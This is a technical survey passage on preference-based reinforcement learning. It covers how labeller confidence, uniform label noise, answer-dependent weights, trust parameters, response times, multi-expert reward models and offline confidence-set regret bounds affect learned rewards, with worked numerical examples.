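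### Where a confidence estimate comes from

Some estimates of confidence come from the labellers, who can state whether one clip is slightly or clearly better. Several labellers can judge the same pair, which shows how much they agree. The program can also time each answer, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better.

Other confidence estimates come from training. Disagreement about a pair within an ensemble of reward models can indicate low confidence. The number of comparisons of similar behaviour shows how much evidence there is. The reward model's loss on a label shows how strongly the label contradicts what the model has learned so far.

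None of these measures is exactly the probability that a label is right. A slow answer may come from a slow person, and an ensemble can agree because its members share a mistake. When four labellers watch the robot hand that only appears to hold an object, they will probably agree, answer quickly and call the preference clear. Confidence estimates can therefore help with slips and near-ties, but wrong labels often receive high confidence when labellers can't see the relevant difference or consistently prefer the wrong thing.

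### Three ways to use the estimate

Write $m$ for a pair's predicted margin and $\Lambda(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the logistic function, so that $P = \Lambda(m)$ and the ordinary loss has slope $P - y$. A program can change this slope in three ways:

- Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives the slope $w(P - y)$.
- Replacing the label with a *soft label* $\tilde y$, such as 0.75 instead of 1, gives $P - \tilde y$.
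- Multiplying the margin inside the logistic function by a number $\alpha$ gives $\alpha(\Lambda(\alpha m) - y)$.

Suppose many people judge one pair and 80% choose segment 1. The fitted margin for this pair is the one where the average slope of the loss is zero.

| Use of confidence | Average slope | Margin at which the fit settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $P - 0.8$ | 1.39 |
| Loss multiplied by 0.5 | $0.5(P - 0.8)$ | 1.39 |
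| Labels softened to 0.75 and 0.25 | $P - 0.65$ | 0.62 |
| Margin multiplied by 0.5 | $0.5(\Lambda(0.5m) - 0.8)$ | 2.77 |

When a network can fit every comparison, multiplying the loss changes only how fast it reaches the fitted margin. When it can't, it fits the pairs with small weights less closely. Soft labels and margin scaling change the margin itself, in opposite directions. Soft labels treat doubt as a sign that the clips are close in value. Scaling the margin treats the labeller as imprecise, and an 80–20 split from an imprecise labeller indicates a larger difference than the same split from a precise one. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the labeller's answers, so an 80–20 split with $\alpha = -0.5$ would give a margin of $-2.77$.

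In practice, most pairs receive a single answer. In that case, only a soft label gives the margin a finite target, which is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for a label of 0.75. With a hard label, the slope of the loss keeps widening the margin, though scaling changes how long it does so. At a margin of 4, when the label agrees with the predicted preference, halving the loss gives a slope of size 0.009, while halving the margin inside the formula gives 0.060.

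### Labels reversed at a constant rate

Under *uniform noise*, every label flips with the same probability $e$, whatever the clips show. If $p$ is the probability that the labeller would choose segment 1 without this noise, the share of recorded labels that favour segment 1 is

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p.$$

With $e = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$, this gives $q = 0.74$. For any $e$ below one half, $q$ exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does, so the order of preference is unchanged, but the preference appears weaker. The log odds, which represent the margin in the Bradley-Terry model, fall from $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ to about 1.05. Even if the labeller's preference is certain, $q$ cannot exceed 0.8, so the log odds cannot exceed $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

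This compression can change what an agent does. Suppose that, compared with standing still, a careful step is worth 1 and a successful leap is worth 4, but the leap succeeds only 30% of the time and otherwise gains nothing. The leap is worth 1.2 on average, so it is the better choice. If labellers compare each outcome only with standing still and 20% of labels flip, the fitted values are about 0.57 for the careful step and 1.32 for a successful leap. The leap now averages 0.40, so the agent takes the careful step.

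If the experimenters know $e$, they can put $e + (1-2e)P$ into the loss in place of $P$. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that labellers answer at random 10% of the time is this correction with $e = 0.05$. Another option is to rewrite each label as

$$\tilde y = \frac{y - e}{1 - 2e},$$

which turns 1 and 0 into 1.33 and −0.33 when $e = 0.2$. These labels average to the right value, since $(0.74 - 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9$. They also lie outside the range of a probability, so a flexible network with one label per pair can lower its loss without limit by widening the margin. The program then needs a cap on the margins.

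Both corrections become unreliable as $e$ approaches one half. Dividing by $1-2e$ multiplies the variance of the label by $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is about 2.8 at $e = 0.2$ and 100 at $e = 0.45$. At $e = 0.45$, a true preference of 0.9 produces only 54% of labels in its favour. Estimating $e$ at 0.46 would then give a corrected preference of 1.0, while estimating it at 0.44 would give 0.83. At exactly one half, the labels for every pair split evenly and contain no information about the preference. Above one half, most labels are reversed, and a program that assumes $e$ is below one half learns the reverse of the reward.

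A single noise rate also can't repair a hidden difference, which may reverse almost every answer on some pairs and none on the rest.

### Weights that depend on the answer

If a pair has true preference probability $p$ and its loss is multiplied by a positive weight $w$, the average slope of the loss is $w(P - p)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability. This slope is zero at $P = p$ for any $w$. So if some reward function gives the right probability for every pair, it remains the best fit under any positive weights that depend only on the pair. In that case, with enough data, poorly chosen weights waste information but do not bias the result. If no available reward function fits all the pairs, the weights determine which pairs the learned function fits best.

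This guarantee fails when the weight depends on the answer. Let labels for segment 1 have weight $w_1$ and labels for segment 2 have weight $w_0$. Setting the average slope to zero gives

$$P = \frac{p\,w_1}{p\,w_1 + (1-p)\,w_0}.$$

If the true probability is $p = 0.7$ and the weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_0 = 0.2$, the fitted probability is 0.92. The weights shift the fitted margin by $\ln(w_1/w_0) = \ln 5 \approx 1.6$, and more data will not remove this error.

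A program produces such weights when it gives more weight to labels that its current reward model predicts. Suppose the weights are again 1 for a label that agrees with the model and 0.2 for one that disagrees. If the model already rates segment 1 higher, its probability for segment 1 settles at 0.92. If a few unlucky early labels made it rate segment 2 higher, the two weights swap, and the formula gives $0.14/(0.14+0.30) \approx 0.32$. The model then keeps rating segment 2 higher although 70% of the labels favour segment 1. This can happen whenever the ratio of the weights, here 5, is larger than the ratio of right to wrong labels, here 7 to 3.

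Other comparisons can correct the model if they involve similar behaviour and most of their labels still carry weight in training. They are less likely to help when the early mistake was systematic, such as favouring tall robots. RIME and TREND both select labels by how well they fit the current reward models, so both have to manage this risk.

How strongly people say they prefer a clip can also depend on which clip they pick. People who pick the truly better clip may say "clearly" more often than people who pick the worse one. If so, weighting comparisons by stated strength exaggerates the margin between the clips, but usually in the right direction. Weighting by the model's own loss can reinforce a preference for either clip, depending on which one the model favoured at first.

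### What near-ties are worth

It seems natural to give near-ties little weight, because labellers make most of their errors there. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is often a mistake. For a linear reward whose segments differ by a feature vector $d$, one answer contributes the Fisher information

$$I = p(1-p)\,d\,d^\top,$$

a standard measure of how precisely data determine the unknown weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even comparison, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. At the same feature difference, an even comparison is therefore worth about 25 comparisons with an almost certain answer.

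The condition about feature difference is important because a weight based only on the closeness of the returns can't distinguish between two kinds of near-tie. When two strides are nearly identical, $d$ is close to zero and the answer gives almost no information. If one robot walks a metre further and the other holds its torso ten centimetres higher, the clips may also be almost equal in value, but the answers show how the labeller trades distance against height.

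Suppose half of the comparisons in a dataset have even odds and half have 90–10 odds, with equal feature differences along the direction of interest. If the even half is dropped, the whole dataset has to be about 3.8 times as large for the same precision. If the even half is kept at a weight of 0.2, the dataset still has to be about 1.7 times as large. The formula already accounts for the random errors in the even half, so dropping or down-weighting it has no benefit.

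Down-weighting is easier to justify when labellers stop following the formula near ties. Someone who always presses "left" when unsure, or picks the smoother video, adds a consistent error that more answers will not remove. Showing the clips in random order removes the bias from the first habit, but the second may need a smaller weight on those comparisons or a different question.

Near-ties also become more common as an agent improves, because most of the behaviours it tries are good. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of comparisons needed by a program that tries random changes and keeps those that win a comparison. If every comparison beats chance by at least a fixed amount $p$, the bound grows as $k/(p^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $k$ is the number of directions that matter and $\varepsilon$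 is how close to flat the objective must be at the end. If reliability instead falls towards chance as the two options get closer in value, the bound grows as $k^2/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16 instead of 4.

The second bound assumes that the labeller reports a signed confidence between −1 and 1 that is close to zero for near-ties. Plain left-or-right answers do not meet this condition. When answers are right only 52.5% of the time, distinguishing them from chance takes on the order of 400 plain votes, or 20 confidence scores that meet the condition. This reduction depends on labellers reliably recognising when they can't tell which clip is better.

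### Confidence from counts, variance and response time

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence by the number of comparisons. In an ordinary fit, a trajectory that won its only comparison can receive an arbitrarily high return. The paper's method puts a Beta($a$, $b$) prior on the probability that the trajectory would beat an average one, which has the same effect as adding $a$ imaginary wins and $b$ imaginary losses against an average trajectory.

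If all the real opponents are average too, a trajectory with $W$ wins and $L$ losses gets the return

$$R = \ln\frac{a+W}{b+L}.$$

With $a = b = 1$, one win gives a return of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and ten wins give $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$. Without the prior, both returns would be infinite. With the imaginary results included, one real win has the same effect on the fit as a soft label of 2/3. In the full method, a network learns $a$ and $b$ for each trajectory from the same comparisons, so a real win affects the return through both the prior and the count.

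A second network then learns a distribution of rewards, and the policy maximises the average over the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. In the paper's illustration, one policy takes a long but predictable route. Another usually finds a shorter route, but its behaviour varies so much that people rarely compare any one version of it. The method favours the long route. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in point-maze and robot-control tasks, especially in the worst cases. Treating rare behaviour as risky is sensible with a fixed dataset, but the method may avoid a good behaviour because few recordings show it.

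The labels in *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) are doubtful because they come from a different task. The program matches clips of a new task, such as opening a window, with clips of an old one, such as pressing a button, by comparing the pattern of distances among the clips. It averages the old labels according to these matches and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. These numbers look like soft labels, but the program then rounds them, so 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1 and the strength of the match is lost. Using the unrounded numbers might not have worked well either, since they were not calibrated probabilities.

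The reward model also represents uncertainty, by predicting a mean and a variance for the reward at each step. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one computed from the means and one from rewards sampled from the predicted distributions, plus a penalty that stops the variance from shrinking to zero. Sampling flattens the logistic curve. If the margin has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, the average predicted probability is about 0.75 instead of 0.95. In the mean-based loss, a label that contradicts this margin has about 20 times the slope of one that agrees, but in the sampled loss it has only about three times the slope. However, most of the experiments gave the sampled loss a weight of only 0.1, so the combined ratio is about 14.

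Across ten pairings of old and new tasks, about 75% of the transferred labels were correct. A Preference Transformer trained on these labels succeeded about 71% of the time, and the version with variances succeeded about 78% of the time. The ordinary version reached 84% when trained on labels computed from the new task's programmed reward. Results for single pairings varied widely between runs. On door closing, for example, the ordinary version averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 49 points. The version with variances was also more robust when Liu and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the programmed labels. Better success rates don't establish that the variance was larger where the labels were wrong, because the added randomness may have helped just by preventing overfitting.

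Response times have a different problem, because people work at different speeds. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by comparing times only within a group, such as the answers of one labeller. The program sorts the group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict a larger margin for the faster ones. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the predicted margins in that order, each measured in favour of the chosen clip, the fit maximises

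$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_n} + 1}.$$

The final 1 in the denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero. Every real comparison should rank above it, so the reward model learns to favour the clip the labeller chose. If the group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability.

Suppose a labeller answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds, and the reward model predicts margins of 1.7 and 0.5. In a plain fit, the loss gradient that widens each margin would have size 0.15 for the first answer and 0.38 for the second. ResponseRank changes these to 0.33 and 0.17, giving the fast answer more influence on the fit. This helps if speed reflects a strong preference, but harms the fit if the labeller hurried and pressed the wrong key.

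In tests with artificial items and simulated response times, about 8% of the choices under the two noisy models were wrong, and response speed varied between groups of answers. ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary fit to match its results. Shuffling the response times removed much of this advantage, so the times provided useful information. A regression that ignored the speed differences between groups did worse than using no response times.

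The control experiments used three simulated robots and a highway-merging task, with 5,000 comparisons each. Kaufmann and colleagues used the true difference in return to measure preference strength. The learned policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error over five runs. Since no human signal could be more accurate than this one, the small gain suggests that knowing the strength of preferences matters less in these tasks with 5,000 labels than it might with fewer. The study's only real response times came from people comparing texts, where they did not help, perhaps because those people were also answering other questions.

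### Trust in whole labellers

Confidence can also belong to a labeller instead of a comparison. In the method TriTrust-PBRL, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, introduced as an extension of PEBBLE, each labeller $k$ has a *trust parameter* $\alpha_k$, and the probability of choosing segment 1 is

$$P_k = \Lambda(\alpha_k m).$$

All labellers share one reward model, and the program learns it together with the trust parameters. A positive $\alpha_k$ means that the labeller's answers count as given. A value near zero means that they hardly count, and a negative value reverses them. The slope of the loss with respect to trust is

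$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum (P_k - y)\,m,$$

where the sum covers all the comparisons that labeller $k$ judged.

For a pair with predicted margin 2 and a labeller with trust 0.5, $P_k = \Lambda(1) \approx 0.73$. If the labeller agrees with the reward model, the slope is $(0.73-1)\times 2 \approx -0.54$, and training raises the trust. If the labeller disagrees, the slope is about 1.46, and training lowers it. On such pairs, trust ends up at about 1.1 for a labeller who agrees 90% of the time, 0 for one who answers at random, and about −1.1 for one who agrees 10% of the time.

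In practice the trust parameters grew without limit or stayed near zero for too long, so Hosseini and colleagues made three changes. They pass each trust parameter through $\tanh$, which keeps it between −1 and 1. They then divide the results by the largest absolute value, so that at least one labeller always has a trust of 1 or −1. Finally, they multiply each labeller's loss by a weight proportional to the size of that labeller's trust. For example, bounded values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.3 become 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, and the fourth labeller's loss also counts half as much as the others', so low trust affects the fit twice. If every labeller answers at random, the division is a weakness because it still raises one of them to full strength.

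Most of the experiments used four simulated labellers, each labelling a separate set of pairs. Three answered according to the programmed reward, and the fourth either reversed every preference or answered at random. Hosseini and colleagues ran each setting ten times and compared the method with ordinary PEBBLE, with RIME, and with MCP, which blends comparisons to reduce the effect of bad labels.

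With a reversed labeller, the method did almost as well as training on the programmed reward at sweeping an object into a target area, while PEBBLE never learned a successful policy. RIME and MCP landed in between. The method also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. On Cheetah, a running task, the method did better than the others but worse than training on the programmed reward. In all three tasks, the learned trust became negative for the reversed labeller and positive for the others. Because a labeller who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, negative trust lets the method use information that a filter would throw away.

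The advantage was smaller with a random fourth labeller. RIME performed about as well for much of the training on the sweeping task, and all the methods were comparable on the Cheetah. This is consistent with the mathematics of uniform noise, since one random labeller in four is equivalent to reversing 12.5% of all labels, which shrinks the margins but does not change their order.

### What fixes the sign

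Changing the sign of the reward and of every trust parameter leaves each product $\alpha_k m$ unchanged, since $(-\alpha_k)(-m) = \alpha_k m$. Each label therefore has the same probability under both versions, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the trust parameters are normalised and the labellers' comparisons overlap enough, the only remaining ambiguities are this reversal and the addition of a constant to the reward. The reversal is serious because an agent that maximises the reversed reward seeks out the worst behaviour.

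Whether the program learns the true reward or its reverse depends on the initial trust parameters. The program sets them all to 0.01, so at first it treats all labellers as equally reliable and fits the average of their answers. With three reliable labellers and one reversed, this average favours the true reward. As the reward model begins to resemble the true reward, the reliable labellers' trust parameters rise and the reversed labeller's turns negative. With three reversed labellers and one reliable, the same steps produce the reversed reward, and the program ends up reversing the reliable labeller's answers. If every trust parameter started at −0.01 instead, even four reliable labellers could lead the program to the reversed reward, with an equally good fit.

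The results for the Walker robot are consistent with this. Hosseini and colleagues varied the mix of five labellers and the number of comparisons, from 500 to 10,000. Two reliable and three random labellers gave moderate results with up to 1,000 comparisons and good ones with 10,000. When reversed labellers dominated, performance stayed low however many comparisons were used. Some mixtures did well at 5,000 comparisons and worse at 10,000, possibly because early mistakes had steered the agent towards uninformative behaviour. It seems that reliable labellers must outnumber reversed ones but need not be a majority of all labellers.

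A few comparisons with undisputed answers would remove the need to depend on a majority. If everyone accepts that an upright walker is better than a fallen one, a reward model that ranks the fallen one higher must have the wrong sign. One labeller whom the experimenters have checked separately would also work.

The proof also assumes that labellers judge some of the same pairs, which they never did in the experiments. The shared reward network probably made up for this, since it gives similar clips similar rewards even when different people judge them. But trust learned this way measures how much a labeller agrees with the rest of the group. If the people who set the task want fast robots but three of the four labellers prefer tall ones, the reward will favour height, and the labeller who prefers fast robots will lose influence.

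### Labellers with different standards

A single trust parameter can scale, cancel or reverse a shared reward, but it can't represent a labeller with different objectives. Hosseini and colleagues consider this a minor issue in robotics, where they expect objectives to be fairly standard. Several other methods assume that labellers differ in more than accuracy.

The reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) turns each state and action into a Gaussian distribution over hidden variables, then computes a reward from a sample of that distribution. A strong penalty keeps every distribution close to one fixed Gaussian, so the predicted rewards stay within a narrow range and fluctuate less when contradictory labels arrive. The method does not try to identify individual labellers.

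They also use confidence to combine several reward models. Model $i$ receives the weight

$$G_i = \frac{e^{D_i}}{\sum_j e^{D_j}},$$

where $D_i$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution for this input lies from the fixed one. With divergences of 1 and 3, two models would receive weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. The reasoning is that a model with nothing specific to contribute stays near the fixed distribution. However, a model that has memorised a wrong label may also move far away from it, so $D_i$ measures how definite a prediction is and doesn't measure whether the prediction is right.

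Xue and colleagues report consistent improvements over PEBBLE on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks with 100 simulated labellers. The labellers varied in how random they were, how much they favoured the end of a clip, how readily they declared a tie, and how often they reversed an answer (0 to 20% of the time). They all computed their preferences from the same programmed reward, so the tests cover many kinds of inaccuracy but not labellers with different underlying preferences.

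Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, worked with labels from 100 real annotators. Their reward model has four parts, called experts, and a further network decides how much each expert contributes to the reward for a given segment:

$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^{\,k}(\sigma).$$

One expert might come to specialise in stability and another in forward progress. On six walking and running datasets, where a score of 100 is expert level, policies trained with four experts averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for a single expert. The gap was negligible with ten annotators and grew as the number rose to 100, which suggests that using several experts helps with disagreement among annotators.

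The experts can learn different standards for different kinds of behaviour but not for different people, because the contributions $g_k$ don't depend on who is judging the segment. If one annotator prefers the tall robot and another prefers the fast one in the same pair, the model has to make the same prediction for both, and its best prediction is an even split. Some of the gain may come from four experts having more parameters than one.

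Yuan and colleagues also tested an offline version of RIME's filter, and argue that it discards informative comparisons near a tie. This fits the Fisher information argument, but their evidence for it is weak. On five robot-arm tasks, the filtered model averaged 62.5% success and an ordinary reward model 62.7%, with the filtered model ahead on two tasks and behind on three. They also write that filtering lowered performance on most of the datasets recorded from near-expert policies, but in their table the filtered model scored higher on all three, though sometimes only slightly. When they reversed a further 30% of the labels at random, the filtered model overtook the single-expert transformer, 59.8 to 57.0, although PrefMoE stayed ahead of both. Filtering therefore seems most useful when many labels are wrong at random.

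*Variational preference learning*, presented in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), distinguishes between labellers. It uses a set of answers from one labeller to estimate a hidden vector $z$, then learns a reward $r(s, z)$ that depends on both the state $s$ and $z$. The model can predict that, given the same pair, one person will choose the tall robot and another the fast one, without treating either person as unreliable. Someone still has to choose which $z$ to use when training the robot.

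## Guarantees that hold when the labeller is modelled correctly

Most of the evidence for the weighting methods comes from experiments, but for simpler settings theorists have proved bounds on the regret of the learned policy. Typically, they show that after $N$ comparisons the regret is below a given bound with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.05. The bound shrinks as $N$ grows, so the theorem also gives a sufficient number of comparisons for any chosen level of regret.

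These theorems need assumptions about the labeller and the data:

- The program knows the *link*, the function that turns a margin into a probability of choosing segment 1. In most papers this is the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model.
- The family of reward functions that the program can fit contains the true one. Theorists call this *realizability*.
- Each answer is independent of the others, given the pairs shown.
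- The compared behaviours have enough coverage of what a good policy would do.

If the link is wrong, the bound may simply not hold.

### Choosing for the least favourable reward

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a theorem of this kind for fixed datasets. An ordinary method fits one reward function and optimises it. Theirs keeps many reward functions and works as follows:

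1. Find the reward function that makes the labels most probable.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the best. These form the *confidence set*.
3. For each policy, compute its average return minus the average return of a reference behaviour, under every reward in the set, and note the lowest result.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest result is highest.

The reference is usually the recorded behaviour itself. Subtracting it is necessary because comparisons only give information about differences in return.

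Suppose a dataset shows a robot walking slowly, walking fast and jumping. There are two candidate rewards, and the choice is between a policy that walks fast and one that jumps. Slow walking is the reference.

| Return relative to slow walking | Fast walk | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 3 |
| Reward B | 1 | −2 |

Twenty comparisons are between the fast walk and the slow walk, and one is between the jump and the slow walk, where the labeller chose the jump. Reward A gives that choice a probability of 0.95 and reward B gives it 0.12, so their log-likelihoods differ by 2.08. The other twenty answers don't help distinguish the two rewards, because both predict the same margin between the fast and slow walks.

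With a slack of 3, both rewards stay in the set. The lowest return is −2 for the jump and 1 for the fast walk, so the method chooses the fast walk. An ordinary fit would use reward A and choose the jump. The fast walk returns 2 points less than the jump if A is true and 3 points more if B is true. A thousand more comparisons of fast and slow walking would not change the method's choice, but one more answer in favour of the jump would widen the gap to 4.16 and remove B, and the method would then choose the jump too.

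The slack controls how often the method throws out the true reward. If the true reward generates the answers, the likelihood of a false one divided by the likelihood of the true one averages at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds $e^3 \approx 20$ at most 5% of the time. With one false candidate and a slack of 3, the true reward therefore stays in the set with probability at least 95%, however many answers there are. With $M$ candidates, a slack of $\ln(M/\delta)$ keeps the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For neural networks and other infinite families, Zhan and colleagues replace $M$ with a count of functions that differ noticeably in their predictions.

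### The bound and its coverage term

Write $D_r(\pi)$ for the amount by which policy $\pi$ beats the reference under reward $r$. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat\pi$ the chosen policy, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $r'$ the reward in the set that is least favourable to $\pi^*$. If $r^*$ is in the set, then $D_{r^*}(\hat\pi)$ is at least the lowest result for $\hat\pi$, which is at least the lowest result for $\pi^*$. Hence

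$$\text{regret} = D_{r^*}(\pi^*) - D_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; D_{r^*}(\pi^*) - D_{r'}(\pi^*).$$

The regret is at most the disagreement about the best policy between two rewards that both explain the labels well. In the example where A is the true reward, the regret is 2 and the disagreement is 5.

Good fit to the labels limits how much the two rewards can disagree about the compared pairs. The coverage coefficient $C$ converts this into a limit on their disagreement about the best policy:

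$$C = \max_r \frac{D_{r^*}(\pi^*) - D_r(\pi^*)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(m_{r^*} - m_r)^2\big]}},$$

where $m_r$ is the margin that reward $r$ gives to a randomly drawn pair from the dataset, and $C$ counts as zero if the ratio is never positive. If a fraction $q$ of the comparisons involve the jump, the numerator is 5 and the denominator is $5\sqrt q$, so $C = 1/\sqrt q$. One jump in 21 comparisons gives $C^2 = 21$. With no jumps at all, $C$ is infinite and the theorem promises nothing about competing with the jump.

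The full bound is

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2 \ln(M_N/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $M_N$ is the count of noticeably different functions. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The number $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the link's smallest slope over all possible margins. For the logistic link, it equals $2 + e^m + e^{-m}$ at the largest possible margin $m$, which is about 5 for $m = 1$ and 150 for $m = 5$. Since the required $N$ grows with $\kappa^2$, that change alone multiplies it by almost 900. This is a worst case, because most pairs in a real dataset have smaller margins than the largest possible one. Uniform noise at a known rate $e$ flattens the link by a factor of $1-2e$, so it multiplies the required $N$ by $1/(1-2e)^2$, the same factor that appears in the variance of corrected labels.

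The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, as long as the data cover it. The recorded reference behaviour has $C = 0$, so with high probability the chosen policy is at least as good. When the program must also learn the dynamics from the recordings, the bound gains a second term, which is proportional to the horizon (the number of steps in a run) and also shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

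The third step of the method is the main practical obstacle, because finding the worst reward for every policy is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty that a program can optimise.

### Covering single steps and covering whole runs

Zhan and colleagues prove that, when learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, regret can stay above a fixed level however large $N$ becomes, even for some datasets that cover every individual step. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where each recorded step has a known reward, it is often enough that the data contain each step a good policy would take.

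A delivery robot at two forks in the road shows how this can happen. The paths rejoin after the first fork, so the robot's position at the second fork doesn't depend on its first turn. Half of the recorded runs go left then right, and the other half go right then left. Every turn appears in half of the runs, but the comparisons only show whether going left is worth more at the first fork or at the second. If the two are worth the same, going left twice could be the best route or the worst.

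Coverage of whole runs rules this out but is hard to achieve. If the best policy makes ten choices and each appears independently in half of the recorded runs, only one run in 1,024 contains all ten. In the worst case, $C^2$ is then 1,024.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has a more favourable bound, in which the difficulty of learning the reward depends on per-step coverage multiplied by the horizon. For ten choices that each appear half the time, this product is 20. This is consistent with the lower bound because the lower bound allows datasets like the one with the two forks, where the turns are correlated. If the recorded robot had picked each turn from its current position alone, all four routes would have appeared. The program could then work out the value of each turn separately and add them up, even for combinations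 it had never seen.

### A confidence set is not a confidence weight

A confidence set contains the true reward with a stated probability. Statisticians call this its coverage probability, which is unrelated to how well a dataset covers behaviour. A confidence weight of 0.8 on a comparison usually doesn't mean that the label has an 80% probability of being correct, because most methods use uncalibrated weights.

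Confidence weighting and confidence sets also deal with different kinds of doubt. In the jumping example, the doubt comes from having only one answer about the jump, even though that answer may be sound. Halving its weight would cut the gap between the rewards from 2.08 to 1.04, but reward A would still fit best and an ordinary method would still jump. The confidence set leads to the cautious choice because it still includes reward B.

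A program can combine the two if the weights lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the pair being compared. Such weights make the set wider, but it still excludes the true reward at most 5% of the time. Weights that depend on the answer, such as higher weights for labels the current model predicts, can raise that rate above 5%.

### Dueling posterior sampling

An agent needs less caution when it can try a behaviour and ask the labeller about it. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over the dynamics and the reward. In each round, the algorithm draws two guesses from this distribution, each covering both the dynamics and the reward. It computes the best policy for each guess, runs both policies, and asks the labeller which run was better. It then uses the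 answer to update the distribution.

If rewards A and B were equally likely at the start, one answer in favour of the jump would raise the probability of A to 0.89. Each draw would then produce a jump 89% of the time, and about one question in five would compare the jump with the fast walk. As the program becomes more certain, the two draws agree more often and the program spends fewer runs on poor behaviour.

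For the proof, Novoseller and colleagues describe each run by how many times it visits each pair of state and action, and learn a reward for every such pair by Bayesian linear regression. They use a linear link, $P = \tfrac12 + m$, with rewards scaled so that every margin lies between −½ and ½. Their bound concerns the total regret of all the runs during learning, averaged over the problems that the prior allows. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, it eventually grows no faster than

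$$S\sqrt{2AT\ln A}.$$

Because this bound grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per step goes to zero. RiverSwim, one of the paper's test problems, has six states and two actions, so the bound is about $10\sqrt T$. If each run lasts 50 steps, a pair of runs can lose at most 1 point in total, so the regret can't exceed $T/100$ even if the program learns nothing. The bound is lower than $T/100$ only after a million steps, or 10,000 comparisons. These figures are only a rough guide because the bound is asymptotic.

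In simulations, the method was competitive with a version of posterior sampling that received numerical rewards. These simulations included logistic labellers, which the proof does not cover. On RiverSwim, most versions did best with slightly noisy labels, because almost noiseless labels made it harder to leave an easy but poor strategy.

### Exploration with large state spaces

Counting visits is impossible when there are too many states. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive one score at the end of each run, and extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons. Their algorithm finds a policy with regret below $\varepsilon$ after roughly

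$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, where $H$ is the horizon, $d$ measures the complexity of the function families, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Doubling the horizon multiplies this number by eight. The constant also depends on how sharply the labeller's choices follow the return.

The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ depends on the environment and the available policies, not on a dataset. It measures how well the best single mixture of experience could cover everything the policies might do. If different policies lead to ten separate rooms, no mixture can give every room more than a tenth of the experience, so $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least 10.

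Chen and colleagues relax the realizability assumption. If the function families only approximate the true functions to within $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ at each step, the bound gains a term of order $C_{\text{cov}}H^2\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ that more data won't reduce. With $C_{\text{cov}} = 10$ and a horizon of 100, the multiplier on $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ is 100,000, so the bound is only informative if the approximation is extremely accurate.

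Their algorithm fits the reward and the value function together and favours optimistic estimates. They show that fitting the reward first and then exploring optimistically can leave the agent stuck where it gathers no useful data, however many runs it makes. Practical methods such as the 2017 loop and PEBBLE also fit the reward first, but they explore differently, so the counterexample doesn't directly apply to them. The bound doesn't cover them either.

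The same paper constructs two-step problems in which the number of runs an agent needs grows as $d^2$ if it receives a reward at each step, but exponentially in $d$ if it receives only a final score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is even weaker feedback than a score.

### Labellers of limited competence

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025; AISTATS 2026) describes a labeller by two numbers, $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The labeller judges by personal reward weights, drawn from a normal distribution around the true weights with standard deviation $1/\lambda$. The value of $\beta$ sets how closely the labeller's choices follow these personal weights. A low $\beta$ produces random errors, whereas a low $\lambda$ makes the labeller consistently prefer something other than the true reward.

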